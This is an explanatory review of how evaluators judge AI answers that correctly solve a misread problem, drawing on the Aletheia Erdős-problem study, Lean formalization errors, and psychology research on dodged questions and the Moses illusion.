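# Visible AI reasoning and evaluators' trust in answers to the wrong problem

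## What a misframed answer is and how trust in it is measured

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate text before they answer, in which they set up the problem, try approaches, calculate and check. Many products show users some version of this text, and users draw on it when deciding whether to believe the answer. People usually worry that the reasoning contains a mistake, but a model can also reason correctly about a different problem from the one the user posed. It is then much less obvious whether seeing the reasoning helps, because it might expose the mix-up or make the answer look better than it is.

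The *intended problem* is the problem the person asking wants solved, including any unstated conditions. A *misframed answer* addresses a different problem, though it may be correct for that problem. The *evaluator* is whoever decides whether to accept the answer, usually a person but sometimes a second language model acting as an *LLM judge*. *Overreliance* means accepting AI output that is wrong, and a misframed answer counts as wrong no matter how good the reasoning behind it is.

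### A clinic's waiting times

Suppose a clinic changes its rule for sorting arriving patients. Its manager asks an AI model whether the new rule shortened waits for patients who go home the same day. The clinic admits 60 of every 100 patients and sends 40 home, both before and after the change.

| Patients | Number | Average wait before (minutes) | Average wait after (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
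| Admitted | 60 | 100 | 70 |
| Sent home | 40 | 50 | 55 |
| Everyone | 100 | 80 | 64 |

The model averages everyone. Before the change that gives (60 × 100 + 40 × 50) / 100 = 80 minutes, and afterwards (60 × 70 + 40 × 55) / 100 = 64. A drop of 16 minutes from 80 is 20%, so the model reports a 20% improvement. The arithmetic is right and the figures match the records. But the manager asked about the 40 patients who went home, and their average wait rose by five minutes. The answer to the manager's question is no. (A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the rule caused either change, but that weakness affects both calculations alike.)

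The model could have gone wrong in more familiar ways. It could have picked out the right patients but made a subtraction error. Or it could have started from a false fact, such as an old average of 60 minutes for the patients sent home, and correctly worked out that waits fell from 60 to 55 minutes. The manager could find the first error by redoing the sums and the second by checking the records. Neither check would reveal the problem with the 20%, because its sums and records are correct, so the manager has to compare the answer with the question.

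Researchers who classify language models' mistakes make a similar distinction, under various names, between misunderstanding a problem and making errors while solving it. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) has one category for problem comprehension, such as computing an area when the question asked for a perimeter, and another for calculation mistakes that follow a correct setup. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) lists "Task Misread" as a separate error type, as when a model judges whether a statement is true instead of simplifying it. Another of its error types, in which the model uses a symbol's usual meaning instead of the definition in the prompt, also produces misframed answers.

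In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) examined by hand 583 problems from a standard mathematics benchmark that the model Llama-3.3-70B had got wrong. They recorded 185 errors of problem understanding, 135 in arithmetic and algebra, and 32 in knowledge of mathematical concepts. Faulty logic was the largest group, at 230. In 53 of the 185 cases the model ignored a condition in the problem, and in 31 it added one. Llama-3.3 is a weak model by the standards of late 2026, so these proportions are a poor guide to current systems. Some problems also fell into several classes, so not all 185 are misframed answers with flawless reasoning. The results do show that people can tell misreading a problem from miscalculating, and that misreading was not rare in at least one model.

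These schemes mostly concern conditions that a problem states, but the intended problem can also include unstated ones. The manager may use "wait" to mean the time from walking through the door, while the records measure it from arrival at the registration desk. An answer about the right 40 patients would then still be misframed, and rereading the request would not reveal the error because the manager never wrote the condition down. Something similar has happened in research mathematics, where AI models correctly proved misread versions of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

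### What the evaluator gets to see

"Showing the reasoning" can mean several things. A *reasoning trace* is the full intermediate text that a model produces before its answer. A *reasoning summary* is a shortened version shown in place of the trace. A *post-hoc explanation* is a justification written after the answer was fixed. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared all three with an answer shown alone. They note that the big American developers withhold the trace and give users what appears to be a summary.

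The developers' manuals confirm this for software built on their models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, no setting returns the raw trace. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but the company's newest models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and offers a summary to developers who opt in, according to *Reasoning models*, its guide for GPT-5.5. *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 3 series, describes the same policy at Google and advises developers to read the summaries when an answer is not what they expected.

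Full traces are easier to get elsewhere. According to *Thinking Mode*, the service run by the Chinese developer DeepSeek returns the model's chain of thought (another name for the trace) alongside the answer. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models also show their traces to whoever runs them, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells those developers not to show the traces to end users, because they may contain harmful material or reveal confidential instructions.

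An experiment with full DeepSeek traces tests something that most customers of the American companies never see. Even a full trace may not show everything that determined the answer. Researchers study how far it does, which they call its *faithfulness*, as a separate subject. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra does more of its thinking outside readable English.

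### Checking the steps and checking the question

An evaluator reading a trace can check whether each step follows from the one before (a *step check*) and whether the problem solved is the intended one (a *question check*), though neither name is standard. Yoshida and colleagues used both kinds of check in a checklist they gave models to follow while reasoning, in order to improve their scores. One question check was "Have all conditions within the text been extracted?", and one step check was whether it is clear what each step does and why it is valid. The checklist raised scores in three families of models, but all the items were used together, so the result doesn't show which kind of check helped. The model that solved the problem also did the checking, rather than an outside evaluator.

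Every step behind the clinic's 20% is correct, but anyone who checks whether it answers the right question will see immediately that it doesn't. Does a visible trace make people more likely to check that?

One hypothesis is that a visible trace helps evaluators notice a misframed answer, because traces tend to begin by restating the problem. Anthropic says that Claude "restates what is being asked" before answering. If the clinic's model had opened with "I need to compare average waits before and after the new rule", the manager could have seen that the question left out the patients who were sent home. Given only "waits fell by 20%", the manager might well assume that the figure included those patients.

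It matters a good deal whether the evaluator sees the restatement. The same Anthropic manual prints two sample summaries for one question, the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. One starts by stating what the model has to find. The other starts "Use Euclidean algorithm" and goes straight into the divisions, so a reader could compare only its final line with the original question. Two samples are too few to show how often summaries omit the restatement, but they show that it can happen.

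The rival hypothesis is that a trace draws the evaluator's attention to the steps, which are sound. Palod and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism, in which readers see familiar problem-solving language and infer that the answer must be right. They offer this as speculation about their results, which did not concern misframed answers in particular. The idea seems more worrying for misframed answers than in general. An evaluator who works patiently through the steps will eventually find a slip, but in a misframed answer each step is sound and adds to the evaluator's confidence. Checking the steps also leaves less time to check whether the answer addresses the right question.

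Both hypotheses could be true, for different people or for the same person on different days. A manager who wrote the question five minutes ago is much better placed to notice that the trace leaves out part of it than a colleague who was only asked to "check the maths".

### Acceptance rates and d′

To tell the hypotheses apart, an experimenter needs both the *correct acceptance rate*, which is the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts, and the *false acceptance rate*, which is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts. Either rate alone is misleading, because an evaluator can get a perfect correct acceptance rate by accepting everything or a false acceptance rate of zero by rejecting everything.

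Psychologists have a standard way to combine the two, signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say yes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people deciding whether to follow AI advice. *Discrimination*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

d′ = z(correct acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

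where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives z = 0, a rate of 84% gives about 1 and a rate of 16% about −1. An evaluator who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0. One who accepts 84% of the right answers and 16% of the wrong ones has a d′ of about 2. The general tendency to accept has its own measure, the response bias c:

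c = −½ × [z(correct acceptance rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

A negative c means the evaluator leans towards accepting answers, whatever their quality. Both formulas assume that the evidence varies equally widely for right and wrong answers.

Here is an invented example of how the two measures come apart.

| | Correct acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace hidden | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
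| Trace shown | 75% | 57% | 0.50 | −0.43 |

With the trace, evaluators accept 75% of the right answers, up from 60%, but they also accept far more of the wrong ones. Their d′, which measures how well they tell right answers from wrong ones, has barely changed, so the trace has mainly made them more willing to accept answers in general. Looking only at the right answers would make the trace seem much more helpful than it was.

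That is not always bad. If 90% of the model's answers are right, the evaluators in the bottom row make the correct call about 72% of the time, against 60% in the top row, simply because saying yes is usually correct. If only half the answers are right, the two rows come out about even. Berger and colleagues make the same point in general terms: when the AI is more accurate than the person, a lean towards acceptance improves results. It also depends on what a mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold, stated for someone hunting errors:

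β* = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [(value of leaving a right answer alone + cost of rejecting it) / (value of catching an error + cost of missing it)]

The evaluator should reject an answer when the evidence is at least β* times as likely if the answer is wrong as if it is right. If 90% of answers are right, and accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, β* is 9, so only strong evidence justifies a rejection. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad, β* falls to 1. On this account, evaluators overrely on answers when they require stronger evidence to reject them than the stakes warrant. A manager about to make the clinic's new rule permanent should be harder to convince than someone who is merely curious about the figures.

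People can also lean towards rejecting an AI's answers. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes, and looked at the cases where the person's own judgement differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. These averages imply a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, meaning that people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones and markedly reluctant to accept the AI's answer. The rates exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, so they are not directly comparable with rates over all answers.

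Palod and colleagues report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This share depends heavily on the proportion of all the answers that were wrong. For the evaluators in the top row of the table, false trust is 40% if half the answers are wrong and 7% if a tenth are, even though they behave identically in both cases.

Most studies also pool all wrong answers, which can hide a trace's effect on trust in misframed ones. Suppose half the wrong answers contain slips and half are misframed, and evaluators accept 40% of each when they see no trace. When they see a trace, they catch more slips, so acceptance of those answers falls to 20%, but the sound steps raise acceptance of misframed answers to 60%. The pooled false acceptance rate is still 40%, so the study reports no effect. The relevant measure here is therefore the false acceptance rate for misframed answers alone.

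### Whether a direct test exists

The obvious experiment would give evaluators some correct answers and some misframed ones, and show the trace for half of each. If the first hypothesis is right, the trace should lower acceptance of the misframed answers and raise d′. If the second is right, the trace should raise acceptance of the misframed answers, and d′ should fall if this happens because evaluators are less likely to check whether the answer addresses the right question. Adding answers with ordinary errors would show whether any effect is specific to misframing. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have done this.

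Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) come closest in the kind of error they test. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, they asked 50 people to examine GPT-5 output in six formats, from a direct answer to elaborate plans, and planted a single error in some of the traces. With a plain step-by-step trace, participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised a false alarm on 7.7% of the correct traces. With a format that sets out a plan first, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%, though slightly more participants named that format as their favourite.

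So people can be very good at the step check when the layout suits them. But the planted errors were wrong calculations and wrong premises. Some of the premises contradicted the problem, which comes close to misframing, but each error was still in one particular step that the reader could find, and the clinic's calculation has no such step. In a separate task, Lim and colleagues asked where the reasoning "shifts to a different interpretation or approach", and only 45% to 64% of responses, depending on the format, named a step. The traces in that task led to correct answers, so these shifts were not departures from the intended problem, but the result gives little reason to think that readers closely track which problem a trace addresses.

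*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) had 100 participants rate different kinds of reasoning text, with 25 participants for each kind. For how well they understood the reasoning, participants rated raw traces from DeepSeek R1 at 3.46 and summaries of those traces at 4.55. These ratings measure how clear the text seems, and a misframed trace could seem as clear as any other.

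The study by Palod and colleagues does vary whether evaluators see a trace, and it records how often they accept right and wrong answers. It does not sort the wrong answers by type of error, so an answer based on a misread problem counts the same as one with a dropped minus sign.

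## Correct proofs of misread Erdős problems

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, separated answers with faulty reasoning from answers to the wrong problem. In December 2025, Google DeepMind set an AI agent called Aletheia to work on 700 open problems that Erdős had posed in papers over decades. The researchers found that most of the agent's valid proofs did not answer the question Erdős had meant to ask.

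### From 700 problems to 13 answers

The problems came from ErdosProblems.com, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched in 2023 to collect Erdős's questions and track progress on them. "Open" on the site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none, so some of the 700 already had solutions in papers that nobody had connected with them.

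Aletheia, which runs on Google's Gemini Deep Think, includes a verifier that checks whether candidate proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose are correct. The verifier passed 212 of the 700 responses as potentially correct. Human mathematicians set aside 12 of these as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended, and graded the other 200.

| Human verdict | Responses | Share of the 200 |
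|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Valid for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Eight of the 13 already had solutions in the literature, which Aletheia had either cited or rediscovered. Feng and colleagues thought none of the other five would make a research paper on its own.

An evaluator who relied entirely on a perfect step check would reject all 137 flawed responses and accept the other 63, but 50 of those 63 (79%) would be misframed. If the evaluator accepted all 200 responses without reading them, 93.5% of the accepted answers would be wrong, so perfect step checking reduces that share to 79%. The false acceptance rate would be 27% across all 187 wrong answers, but 100% for the misframed ones.

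Aletheia may have misread far fewer than 79% of the problems it was given. Open problems are hard and misread versions are often easy, so valid proofs come disproportionately from misreadings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misreads 100 of 1,000 problems, and solves 60% of the misread versions and 2% of the 900 problems it reads correctly. It then has 60 valid proofs of misread problems and 18 of correctly read ones, so 77% of its valid proofs are misframed even though it misread only 10% of the problems. If it solved 95% of the problems however it read them, as it might with homework exercises, only 10% of its valid proofs would be misframed.

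Something like this probably happened with Aletheia, since Feng and colleagues say the unintended readings often led to trivial solutions. If so, the danger is greatest when the intended problem is very hard and a similar one is easier. The clinic manager's question isn't like that, so 79% would be a poor estimate of how often such a manager gets a misframed answer.

### How the problems went astray

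The most common cause of misreading was a technical term with more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but the team had not given Aletheia those explanations. One misread term was "convolution", a way of combining two functions f and g. In additive convolution, the value at n is the sum of f(a) × g(b) over all pairs with a + b = n. In Dirichlet convolution, the pairs are those with a × b = n. If f and g always equal 1 and only positive whole numbers count, the first gives 5 at n = 6 and the second gives 4. A correct proof about one kind of convolution can therefore have no bearing on the other.

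An evaluator who compared such a proof with the prompt would find nothing wrong, because both readings fit the word in the prompt. As with the clinic's "wait", the prompt left a condition unstated, but here someone had written it down elsewhere on the site.

In other cases the site had miscopied a problem or left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. Sometimes the mistake was in Erdős's own writing.

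### Erdős-75

Problem 75 on Bloom's site is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some pairs. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to give every two joined points different colours. An independent set is a group of points with no lines between them. As stated on the site, the problem is to find a graph whose chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest infinity beyond that of the counting numbers, but whose finite pieces contain very large independent sets. For every ε > 0, every sufficiently large finite piece with n points must have an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) points.

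Aletheia answered that such a graph exists. It relied on a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020, which supplies graphs of chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any finite piece that needs many colours must be enormous. The proof goes as follows:

1. Choose a graph in which every piece that needs k colours, for k of 3 or more, has at least 2^(2^(k−3)) points.
2. Then a piece with n points needs at most log₂(log₂ n) + 3 colours.
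3. Points of the same colour are never joined, so the most common colour forms an independent set of at least n / (log₂(log₂ n) + 3) points.
4. The divisor grows so slowly that this eventually exceeds n^(1−ε), however small ε is.

With 65,536 points, for example, seven colours are enough, so there is an independent set of at least 9,363 points. The argument is sound, and the problem it solves is not trivial.

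But it was not the intended problem. The site had accurately copied the question from a 1995 paper in which Erdős himself misstated it. He had stated it correctly in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi, and again in another 1995 paper. For a stronger form of the problem, Feng and colleagues say the missing condition is that the graph itself must have only ℵ₁ points. A second DeepMind model had produced a proof of that stronger form, and the team had to repair one step. The graph in that proof has more than ℵ₁ points, so it does not meet the condition Erdős left out.

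The team learned of the mistake only when it consulted outside experts. This case is awkward for the hypothesis that traces help by restating the problem, because a trace that restated Erdős-75 word for word would have matched the website, which matched a paper by Erdős. To spot the discrepancy, an evaluator had to know the other papers or have a good sense of the question's purpose. Erdős-75 also gave people less reason for suspicion than Erdős-124, another problem with a flawed statement. That flaw had been easier to notice because the solution to the supposedly open problem followed trivially from known results.

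### Who noticed, and what it took

Most of the first human graders were not specialists in the relevant fields. Their job was to narrow down the candidates quickly, even if that meant some loss of accuracy, and they reduced the number to 27. Specialists on the team then examined those closely and asked people outside the team when they were unsure whether a result was new.

It is not entirely clear when most of the 50 misframed proofs were set aside. A flow chart in the paper shows expert evaluation reducing 63 correct responses to 13. But if only 27 candidates reached the experts, including all 13 successes, then at most 14 of the misframed proofs did. The initial graders must then have set aside at least 36, whether because they recognised that the proofs addressed the wrong problem or for some other reason. If they did recognise this, it is encouraging, because it means people without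 specialist knowledge can catch many misframed answers when the solution looks too easy.

In the last stage, Feng and colleagues checked whether the remaining solutions were already published and whether they addressed the intended problem. They call this the "lengthiest and most arduous step" of the project. They attribute more of the difficulty to the literature search than to misreadings, but add that misreadings sometimes took considerable effort to diagnose.

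The study doesn't show whether seeing the reasoning helped the graders, because they all had written proofs and no second group graded the bare answers for comparison. Such a comparison would be odd in mathematics, where a bare "yes" to an open problem is worth very little. The team did scan Aletheia's reasoning traces for the three rediscovered solutions, to make sure that the agent had not copied a published one. The study is good evidence that, among valid proofs, answers to a misread problem can outnumber correct answers, but it doesn't show how a trace affects an evaluator's trust.

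### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Mathematicians can now have a computer check the steps of a proof. In Lean, the most widely used system for AI proofs, someone writes the problem as a formal statement, a person or model writes a formal proof, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step is valid. This is about as close as anything comes to the perfect step check imagined above.

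In *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem*, a thread that Asher (2026) started on a Lean users' forum, Joseph Myers wrote that formal proofs would have caught the 137 flawed responses. He added that they would be much less help in deciding whether the 63 valid solutions had proved anything interesting. Kevin Barreto, who worked on the Aletheia study, replied that he had pushed for automatic translation into Lean, but his colleagues turned the idea down because of the effort needed to verify that the translated statements were right.

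Barreto had encountered the problem a month earlier with Erdős-728, which asks how large a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. Without further restrictions, this is trivial. If a and b both equal n, then a + b − n is also n, and both products are n! × n!, so the first divides the second. Since this works for every n, a + b − n can be as large as we like. The question is only interesting with extra conditions that rule out such cases, and Bloom's site did not make clear which conditions Erdős intended.

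According to Sothanaphan's *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Barreto announced a Lean proof on 4 January 2026 from Harmonic's Aristotle system, which had worked from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one reading of the problem, but people on the site's forum discussed what Erdős had probably wanted and concluded that this was only a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle the version the forum had settled on, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof of that version. It requires a and b both to stay below n by a fixed proportion, and the gap to lie between two chosen multiples of log n.

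Lean correctly accepted both proofs, but the first did not solve the intended problem. People arguing about what the problem meant took about a day to discover this. Once they had stated it properly, the AI systems solved that version too.

Translation into Lean can also introduce misreadings. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of them open conjectures, and classifies 291 statements that contributors repaired because they did not capture the intended mathematics. In 252 cases (87%), the mistake arose in writing the Lean version of an accurate and explicit source. Another 23 involved unstated conventions in the source, and 16 came from the source itself, including Erdős-728. One faulty definition was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it required every coefficient to be odd, including the infinitely many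 zeros beyond the highest power. Since zero is even, no polynomial qualified, and any claim about "all such polynomials" would have been true simply because there were none.

Human reviewers must approve every contribution, but they missed these mistakes. The maintainers later audited 100 statements of solved problems and supporting facts and found that at least 14 were unfaithful to their sources. Seven of the 14 were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, and four were impossible to prove. Only the other three weakened the original claim, so that a model could succeed without proving what the source intended.

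Even an error rate of three in a hundred is a problem, because automated provers find the weak statements. The maintainers regularly run provers over the whole collection, and they report that inspecting the resulting proofs and disproofs by hand "primarily reveals misformalizations". The same selection effect appeared in the Aletheia study. The maintainers sensibly use surprising proofs to find bad statements, and have a person check the wording whenever anyone proves an open conjecture.

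Sometimes it is unclear even afterwards which version of a problem counts. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) review an AI agent that resolved nine formal statements drawn from seven Erdős problems, and they regard only four of the seven problems as unambiguously resolved. The answer to Erdős-741 depends on what Erdős meant by "density", which is roughly the share of the whole numbers that a set takes up in the long run. That share need not settle on a single value. The agent disproved the conjecture for densities that do settle, and proved it for upper density, the highest level that the share keeps returning to. The conjecture remains open for the lowest such level.

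Formal proof, however, makes it much easier to check that the right question was answered. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, discuss a 199-page AI proof about the Riemann zeta function whose formal statement takes up nine lines and uses a standard library's definition of the function. A reader who trusts Lean can ignore the 199 pages and concentrate on the nine lines. If long chains of sound steps do distract evaluators from the question, a machine-checked proof should remove much of the distraction, but nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers spend the time they save examining the statement.

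### Erdős problems and misreading in late 2026

Aletheia succeeded in 13 of 700 attempts, a little under 2%, in December 2025, and AI systems have since done much better. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Adamczewski and Bloom call the solutions to this and two other well-known Erdős problems a watershed for AI in mathematical research. In August, Bloom made a benchmark of 68 conjectures, choosing those he considered the most interesting and difficult of the 652 problems still open on his site. People and AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

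The benchmark also deals with misframing by settling the question before any model starts work. Contributors to the Formal Conjectures collection had already written 50 of the 68 statements. Epoch AI, a research group, generated the other 18 automatically, and Bloom checked each of them against the original problem. Where Erdős had left several possible questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured the spirit of the problem, usually the hardest. A model then has to prove or disprove exactly that statement. This approach requires someone like Bloom, who knows the problems well and has the time.

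That is harder to arrange when hundreds of results arrive at once. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from many areas of mathematics, and many of the 17 solutions came from this release. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but that as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The statements may still be correct, and definitions as standard as the zeta function's leave little room for error. Readers also had little of the model's reasoning beyond the papers themselves. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and Leech and colleagues object that the company labelled these "reasoning traces".

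Mathematical results alone cannot show how often current models misread a question, because most failed attempts go unpublished. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from another field. It tested 17 models on 236 questions about language and literature, some of which contained false assumptions or deliberately altered wording. One question quotes Othello's "Excellent wretch!" speech and asks how it shows his jealous suspicions about Desdemona. The correct answer is that it doesn't, because he does not yet suspect her.

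Claude Fable 5 did best overall, with 72.3% of the available marks from human graders. The 17 models averaged 25.4% on the 20 questions in the category that includes misleading premises and altered wording. Foster and colleagues describe a recurring error in which a model gives a familiar interpretation without paying close attention to the wording. Aletheia did something similar with "convolution", although it had less information to work from.

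The 25.4% average does not mean that the models misread three in four questions, because it includes small models and two that had no training in following instructions, the marks allow partial credit, and some answers failed for lack of literary knowledge. Scores from an automated judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, better show what an evaluator would face. On the same 20 questions, it gave the models 85.1% for relevance but only 22.4% for covering the points in the expert's answer, so the typical response stayed on the subject but missed what the question was testing.

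## Listeners who miss that a speaker answered another question

Speakers sometimes answer a different question on purpose. A politician who would rather not discuss drugs may talk about health care instead, and what he says may be sensible. *The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) reports four experiments on whether listeners notice. Often they don't, as long as the question he answers is similar to the one he was asked.

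### One answer to three questions

Participants watched or heard a mock political debate. The first speaker was asked about education and answered the question. The second was asked about health care, illegal drugs or, in one study, the War on Terror. He gave the same answer about the cost of health care each time, beginning "I am glad you asked me about this." Participants then identified the question he had been asked from four options: education, health care, drugs and the War on Terror. Rogers and Norton counted a dodge as detected if the participant chose correctly.

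| Study | Listeners | Health care question | Drugs question | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (video) | 333 | 85% | 45% | Different viewing instructions |
| 2 (audio) | 243 | 82% | 54% | War on Terror question: 70% |
| 3 (video) | 275 | 84% | 67% | Health care question, halting answer: 84% |
| 4 (video) | 288 | 85% | 39% | Question on screen: 95% (health care), 88% (drugs) |

In the first study, people who forgot the drugs question did not guess at random. Of those who heard it, 40% said the speaker had been asked about health care, the topic of the answer, compared with the 25% expected from guessing alone. Only about 15% chose education or the War on Terror.

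The health care result probably overstates how many people remembered the question, because anyone who had forgotten it could work it out from the answer. The War on Terror result is more informative. As with the drug question, the answer pointed to the wrong question, yet 70% remembered the right one, compared with 54% for drugs. Rogers and Norton attribute this difference to similarity, and a separate group did rate drugs as closer to health care than the War on Terror was. The terrorism question may also have been more memorable.

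The size of the effect is uncertain. Recall of the drugs question ranged from 39% to 67% across the studies, and every study used the same answer about health care, so the results don't show how often dodges succeed in general.

### Judging the speaker instead of the answer

Rogers and Norton think listeners miss the switch because their attention is limited and partly taken up with judging the speaker. People hearing someone new automatically ask themselves whether they like and trust him. They also assume, as the philosopher Paul Grice argued, that speakers in a conversation are trying to be relevant. So they don't check whether an answer fits the question unless the answer is far off topic.

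The first study tested this by varying the instructions. Among people who heard the drugs question, 39% of those told just to pay attention could identify it afterwards, compared with 25% of those told to notice how they felt about the speakers and 69% of those told to notice whether the speakers answered their questions. The difference between 39% and 25% was not significant, which Rogers and Norton take as a sign that people evaluate the speaker by default. But with about 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and they acknowledge that the causal account needs more research. The increase to 69% is much more certain, although those participants also knew they would have to recall the questions.

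In the second study, listeners rated from 1 to 6 how much they liked and trusted the speaker and how honest and capable he seemed. He averaged 3.46 when he answered the question he was asked, 3.28 when he dodged the question about drugs and 2.75 when he dodged the one about terrorism. The first two scores did not differ significantly.

Among listeners who heard the terrorism question, those who remembered it rated the speaker much lower than those who didn't (a correlation of −0.49), but among listeners who heard the drugs question, remembering it made almost no difference (0.08). Many people therefore remembered the question and still didn't mark the speaker down. They may have thought health care was close enough to drugs, or they may never have compared the answer with the question. Counting everyone who remembered the question as having detected the dodge therefore probably overstates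 detection.

The third study added a speaker who answered the right question badly, with the same words plus pauses, "um"s and "uh"s. He scored 2.78, well below the 3.24 for the fluent speaker who dodged. Listeners remembered the halting speaker's question better (84% against 67%) but liked him less. Poor delivery can therefore lower a speaker's ratings more than answering the wrong question does. However, Rogers and Norton asked listeners to rate the speaker, not whether they accepted what he said.

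### Keeping the question on screen

In the fourth study, some viewers could read the question on the screen while the speaker answered. Recall of the drugs question rose from 39% to 88%, close to the 95% for viewers whose speaker answered the question he was asked. Adding that one line of text produced the largest improvement in any of the four studies.

It is less clear how the line of text had its effect. Keeping a question on screen throughout an answer can help people remember it, whether or not they compare it with the answer. The study shows that a visible question prevents viewers from misremembering it as the one the speaker answered. It doesn't show that they thought any worse of his dodge, because it reports no ratings of the speaker.

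Television captions often reduce a question to a vague topic such as "the economy". Rogers and Norton suspect that such a caption might even help a speaker dodge, because his answer can fit the caption without answering the question.

### The Moses illusion

Research on a different mistake suggests that people can overlook a mismatch even when it is in front of them. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, even though they know it was Noah. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* includes another version, which asks for the famous line Louis Armstrong spoke when he first set foot on the moon.

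Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the effect in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable, but people who had the relevant knowledge still gave the illusory answer 52.3% of the time. When they turned the questions into true-or-false statements that began with the wrong name, the rate fell to 26.5%. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, give these figures and report four experiments of their own, with 914 people in total.

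Their participants answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted in this way. Every question included a "can't say" or "can't be answered" option. In the first experiment, people gave the illusory answer to 49% of the distorted questions. In the second, they did so 52% of the time even on questions where they later supplied the correct name.

Financial incentives barely helped. In the last two experiments, some students gained 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, so they could earn up to €12. They gave the illusory answer to 39% of the distorted questions, compared with 45% for students without the incentive. But they did not get significantly more questions right, and mostly just chose "don't know" more often, which cost them nothing. If spotting a distorted question counts as a hit and objecting to a sound one as a false alarm, the averages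 imply a d′ of about 1.1 with or without the incentive.

*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) summarises earlier experiments by Reder and Kusbit which suggest that people miss the error, rather than noticing it and politely answering the question the experimenter must have meant. If people were noticing errors and overlooking them, they should find it easier to report errors than to ignore them, but they were faster and more accurate when told to ignore them. They also spent at least as long reading the wrong word when they missed the error as when they caught it, which suggests they weren't skipping the word. Studying the relevant facts beforehand didn't help them catch more errors.

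These researchers favour the explanation of partial matching, in which people accept a question once enough of it fits what they know. Moses fits well enough because he is a biblical patriarch with a connection to water. Erickson and Mattson found that the illusion disappeared when they put Nixon's name in the question instead.

Context also affects whether people notice a problem with a question. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) tabulates two decades of such studies, including one by Barton and Sanford that asked people where to bury the survivors of a crash. Depending on the wording, 26% to 46% of people objected when it was a plane crash, and 73% to 93% when it was a bicycle crash. People expect burials after a plane crash, so they scrutinize the word "survivors" less.

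### What reduces the illusion

Kamas and colleagues found that telling people to look for errors did little to help. One group of students answered questions while watching for distortions, and another only had to press a button marked "distorted" or "normal". The first group treated 37% of the distorted questions as sound and the second 38%. The second group was more willing to call any question distorted, but was not significantly better at telling which ones were. Instructions can make some difference, though. In a Dutch study in Büttner's table, people told to put accuracy first fell for 18.3% of the distorted questions, compared with 32.9% for those told to balance accuracy with speed.

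Highlighting the exact word helped less than one would expect. When Kamas and colleagues printed the wrong name in capitals, as in MOSES, people missed 25% of the distortions, down from 34%. Part of that improvement came from people being more willing to object, since they also rejected more sound questions that had a word in capitals. Asking people beforehand about something that distinguished the wrong name, such as which sea Moses parted, was more promising. Büttner's table gives an illusion rate of 30% after such a question, compared with 42% after an irrelevant one.

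Knowing the subject also helps. *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) tested graduate students on questions inside and outside their fields. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite the study as evidence that expertise weakens the illusion.

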